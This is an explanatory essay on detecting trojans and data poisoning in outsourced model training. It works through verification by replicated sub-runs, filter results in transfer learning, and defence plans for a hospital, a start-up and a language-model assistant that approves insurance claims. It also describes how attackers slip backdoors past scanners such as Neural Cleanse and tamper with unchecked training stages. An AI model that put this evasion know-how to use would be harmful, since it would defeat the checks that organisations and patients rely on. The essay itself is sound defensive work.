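Verification of training breaks the pattern. Write $T(W_0, D, s)$ for the weights that honest training produces from the starting weights $W_0$, the data $D$ and the schedule $s$. Replaying or replicating the training asks whether the weights $W$ that came back satisfy

$$W \approx T(W_0, D, s)$$

to within the noise of the hardware. The client supplies everything on the right-hand side. If $D$ contains enough poisoned letters, every honest provider returns a similarly trojaned model and the check passes. A developer with poisoned data can certainly pay for such a check, but it gives no protection against the data supplier.

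Jia and colleagues showed the same thing for the starting weights by giving honest and dishonest servers a model that already contained a trojan and asking them to continue its training. The method flagged every dishonest server and no honest one, but did not flag the trojan they had all been given. It was designed to work this way, but a client would be wrong to conclude that the model is clean because all servers passed.

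The survey's claim was reasonable at the time, since none of the defence families it listed checks a training run. The claim now needs an exception for defences that compare the training with the client's order, because they can't find a fault in the order itself. Harrow should therefore finish checking its letters and its base model before it pays anyone to verify the fine-tuning.

### Being applicable is not the same as working

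A second limit is the attacker's strength. Jia and colleagues found that an attacker who controlled the training could often get a trojan past Neural Cleanse, even if it was the kind of trojan the method was built to detect. A client can run the same scan on a model returned by a training service, but a success rate measured on poisoned datasets is therefore weak evidence of how well the scan will work there.

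Stronger attackers don't always get past defences, though. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025), defences that work on a network's weights easily countered the stealthy attacks of the time, including those that require control of training. Attackers have since had reason to adapt, and Abad and colleagues already list an attack that is also hard to find in the weights. It is better to check which attacker a defence was tested against than to assume that it fails one step further down the supply chain.

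Abad and colleagues found that a defence that beats a sophisticated attack can still fail against a crude one. Compatibility clustering, which filters training data, left BadNets with a success rate of 93.8% on CIFAR-100, although BadNets is the oldest and simplest attack in the field. They compared kinds of trigger, not scenarios, but the result still means a developer in the first scenario can't skip the simple tests just because a method has passed harder ones.

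#### When the data and the model both come from outside

The three scenarios treat each supplier separately, but users often train only the last few layers of a downloaded network on data they collected elsewhere. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Transfer Learning*, tested whether filters still work in this case. They took an image network pre-trained on one collection, kept most of it fixed, and trained a new final classifier on CIFAR-10. One in five of the images with the attacker's target label was poisoned.

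| Filter | Poison found, BadNets | Clean images removed, BadNets | Attack success afterwards, BadNets | Attack success afterwards, blended trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 92.2% | 89.1% |
| Activation clustering | 71.9% | 5.6% | 76.0% | 82.5% |
| Spectral signatures | 49.8% | 37.2% | 59.2% | 39.2% |
| ASSET, with 1,000 clean images | 32.2% | 1.2% | 64.7% | 87.1% |

Activation clustering found none of the images carrying the blended trigger, a faint pattern laid over the whole image. Spectral signatures did better but also removed more than a third of the clean data. Both filters need a network that has learned to represent the trigger strongly. A fixed network doesn't learn from the poisoned images, so they stay mixed in with the clean ones.

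The filters are defences for the first scenario, and the user here can run them because they have the dataset. They fail because the pre-trained model came from a third party, as in the third scenario. A developer with enough computing power could avoid this by training the whole network for the filtering step, then returning to the less compute-intensive method for the final model.

Zhang and colleagues also describe a harder case, in which one dishonest supplier provides both the model and the data and uses the same trigger in each. If the user cleans only one, the other is still compromised. Their defence starts with a few examples and neurons identified as most likely to be clean, then gradually adds more. It needs no separate clean dataset, and it outperformed 14 existing methods in their tests on images. The easier precaution for a buyer is to get the data and the model from different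 companies.

### A hospital that trains on public images

Suppose a hospital wants a classifier that sorts photographs of skin lesions into "refer" and "routine". It downloads 60,000 images from six public collections and trains a network from scratch on its own machines. Its dermatologists have also labelled 2,000 photographs that the hospital took itself.

The hospital is in the most favourable scenario and should start with the data:

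1. Compare the images with the curators' hashes, where these exist, and record which collection each image came from.
2. Run a filter on each label, and have a dermatologist look at what it removes. Rare lesions also look unusual to a filter, and the hospital can't afford to lose them.
3. Train with a poison-suppressing method and compare the result with ordinary training on the 2,000 trusted photographs.
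4. Search the finished network for a trigger.

The last step needs adjusting when there are only two classes, because Neural Cleanse looks for a class whose patch is far smaller than the others' and two classes provide no majority to compare with. If the patches cover 20 and 100 pixels, the median is 60 and each size is 40 away from it, so both classes get an anomaly index of 1/1.4826, or 0.67. Any two different sizes give the same index, so the test could never flag either class.

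The hospital can get a better comparison by training one small model on each collection. If 20 pixels are enough to make the main network output "routine" but five of the six small models need about 100, the main network probably learned a shortcut from the sixth collection. The small models can also provide a second opinion later. If five of them output "refer" and the main network outputs "routine", a dermatologist should look at the photograph. One poisoned collection can affect only one of the six small models if the collections don't share images, but public collections often do.

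A small mark that reliably changes a model's output from "refer" to "routine" is reason enough to reject the model, whether an attacker planted the association or the model learned it by accident, for example because one clinic drew ink circles around harmless moles. Such a natural trojan could also hurt patients. The hospital can delete the images responsible and train again, which requires little more than computing time.

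The remaining risk is a trigger that resembles ordinary variation in skin or lighting and appears only on correctly labelled images. Abad and colleagues tried three detectors on trojans planted by a clean-label attack called Narcissus, and none detected the successful trojans. The attacker would still have to get the trigger into a photograph taken at the hospital, and a dermatologist who reviews a sample of "routine" cases may catch some of the errors.

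### A start-up that rents its computing power

A start-up wants a classifier that spots manufacturing faults in its products. It took and labelled all 200,000 product photographs itself and needs an outside service only for the training.

Before signing a contract, the start-up should check whether the service releases intermediate weights. If it doesn't, most later checks are impossible, which is a good reason to choose another service. The start-up should then freeze the data, the script and the random seeds, record their hashes, and secure the accounts it will use to submit the job.

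Jia and colleagues suggest testing providers in advance by having several of them run the same small training job on made-up data. A provider that fails twice is easy to drop at this stage, but passing shows only that a provider was honest on a job of no value.

For the real job, suppose the start-up splits the training into 40 sub-runs and has accounts with five providers. It repeats the last four sub-runs and six others, chosen at random, with all the other providers. The replication adds 10/40 × 4, or 100%, to the computing bill. If every check works perfectly, a provider that tampers with any of the last four sub-runs is certain to be caught. One that tampers with five of the first 36 is caught with a probability of

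$$1-\frac{\binom{31}{6}}{\binom{36}{6}} \approx 62\%$$

and one that tampers with a single early sub-run only 17% of the time, though later honest training may weaken what it planted.

The check also became unreliable when Jia and colleagues raised the learning rate tenfold, because the honest models then differed too much from one another. Honest results vary more at the start of training, so the start-up should keep most of its checks for the later stages, when the learning rate is usually lower.

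If a sub-run fails and fails again when repeated, the start-up should reject all the provider's weights, including earlier unchecked ones, and start again elsewhere. It should also reject a delivered file that differs from the last set of weights it verified. A suspicious result from a scan of the finished model justifies further tests, but a clean result adds only a little confidence, because Neural Cleanse performed poorly against attackers who ran the training.

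The main remaining risk is brief tampering in an unchecked sub-run. The start-up could be more certain if it replicated every sub-run, but its computing bill would then be five times the original. That would be hard to justify for a classifier that looks for scratches on kettles, and having a worker check a few passed kettles each day would do more good.

### Harrow

Harrow has suppliers of all three kinds, so it can save effort by first removing those it doesn't need. For example, the German adapter came from an anonymous uploader, but Harrow has 50,000 claim letters and could train its own, which takes less work than proving that a stranger's is safe.

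It should then work through the remaining ingredients in the order in which it uses them:

1. Check the base model's signature and scan the model for a trigger.
2. Check the letters' hashes, filter them by supplier, and have staff reread a sample of the replies and rankings.
3. Fine-tune in trusted hardware or save the weights at intervals, so that another provider can repeat a few stretches.
4. Scan and test the finished assistant, because some trojans in a base model show only after fine-tuning.
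5. Filter incoming letters and keep an employee in charge of every payment.

The base model comes first because the later steps can't make up for a bad one. If Harrow discovered the problem after fine-tuning, it would have to pay for the fine-tuning again.

A mismatched signature is grounds for immediate rejection, but a scanner flag isn't, since most flagged models may be clean. Harrow should reject the assistant if letters containing a candidate phrase repeatedly produce harmful replies, such as approvals of claims the letters don't support, and the same letters without the phrase don't.

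Harrow would then need to know whether to replace the base model, the purchased data or the cloud provider. It could fine-tune the base model again on a machine it controls, using only letters and replies written by its own staff. If the phrase still triggers the trojan, the base model is almost certainly responsible. If it doesn't, the purchased data or the cloud provider is the more likely source, and Harrow can add one supplier's data at a time. This second result is less conclusive, because a small set of letters may not teach the assistant enough for the trojan to show.

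Blocking the phrase would be quicker, but it would leave the trojan in place. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) warns that other triggers can remain even after a defender correctly identifies the original one. Harrow can block the phrase for the few days it takes to replace the ingredient, but shouldn't treat this as a repair.

The largest remaining risk lies in the base model, which no scanner can prove is free of trojans. Reese and colleagues advise organisations to combine careful sourcing, provenance checks, run-time filtering and continuous monitoring because no single safeguard is enough. Harrow's most valuable remaining protection is probably the employee who approves the replies, as long as the work doesn't become so routine that the employee stops reading them.
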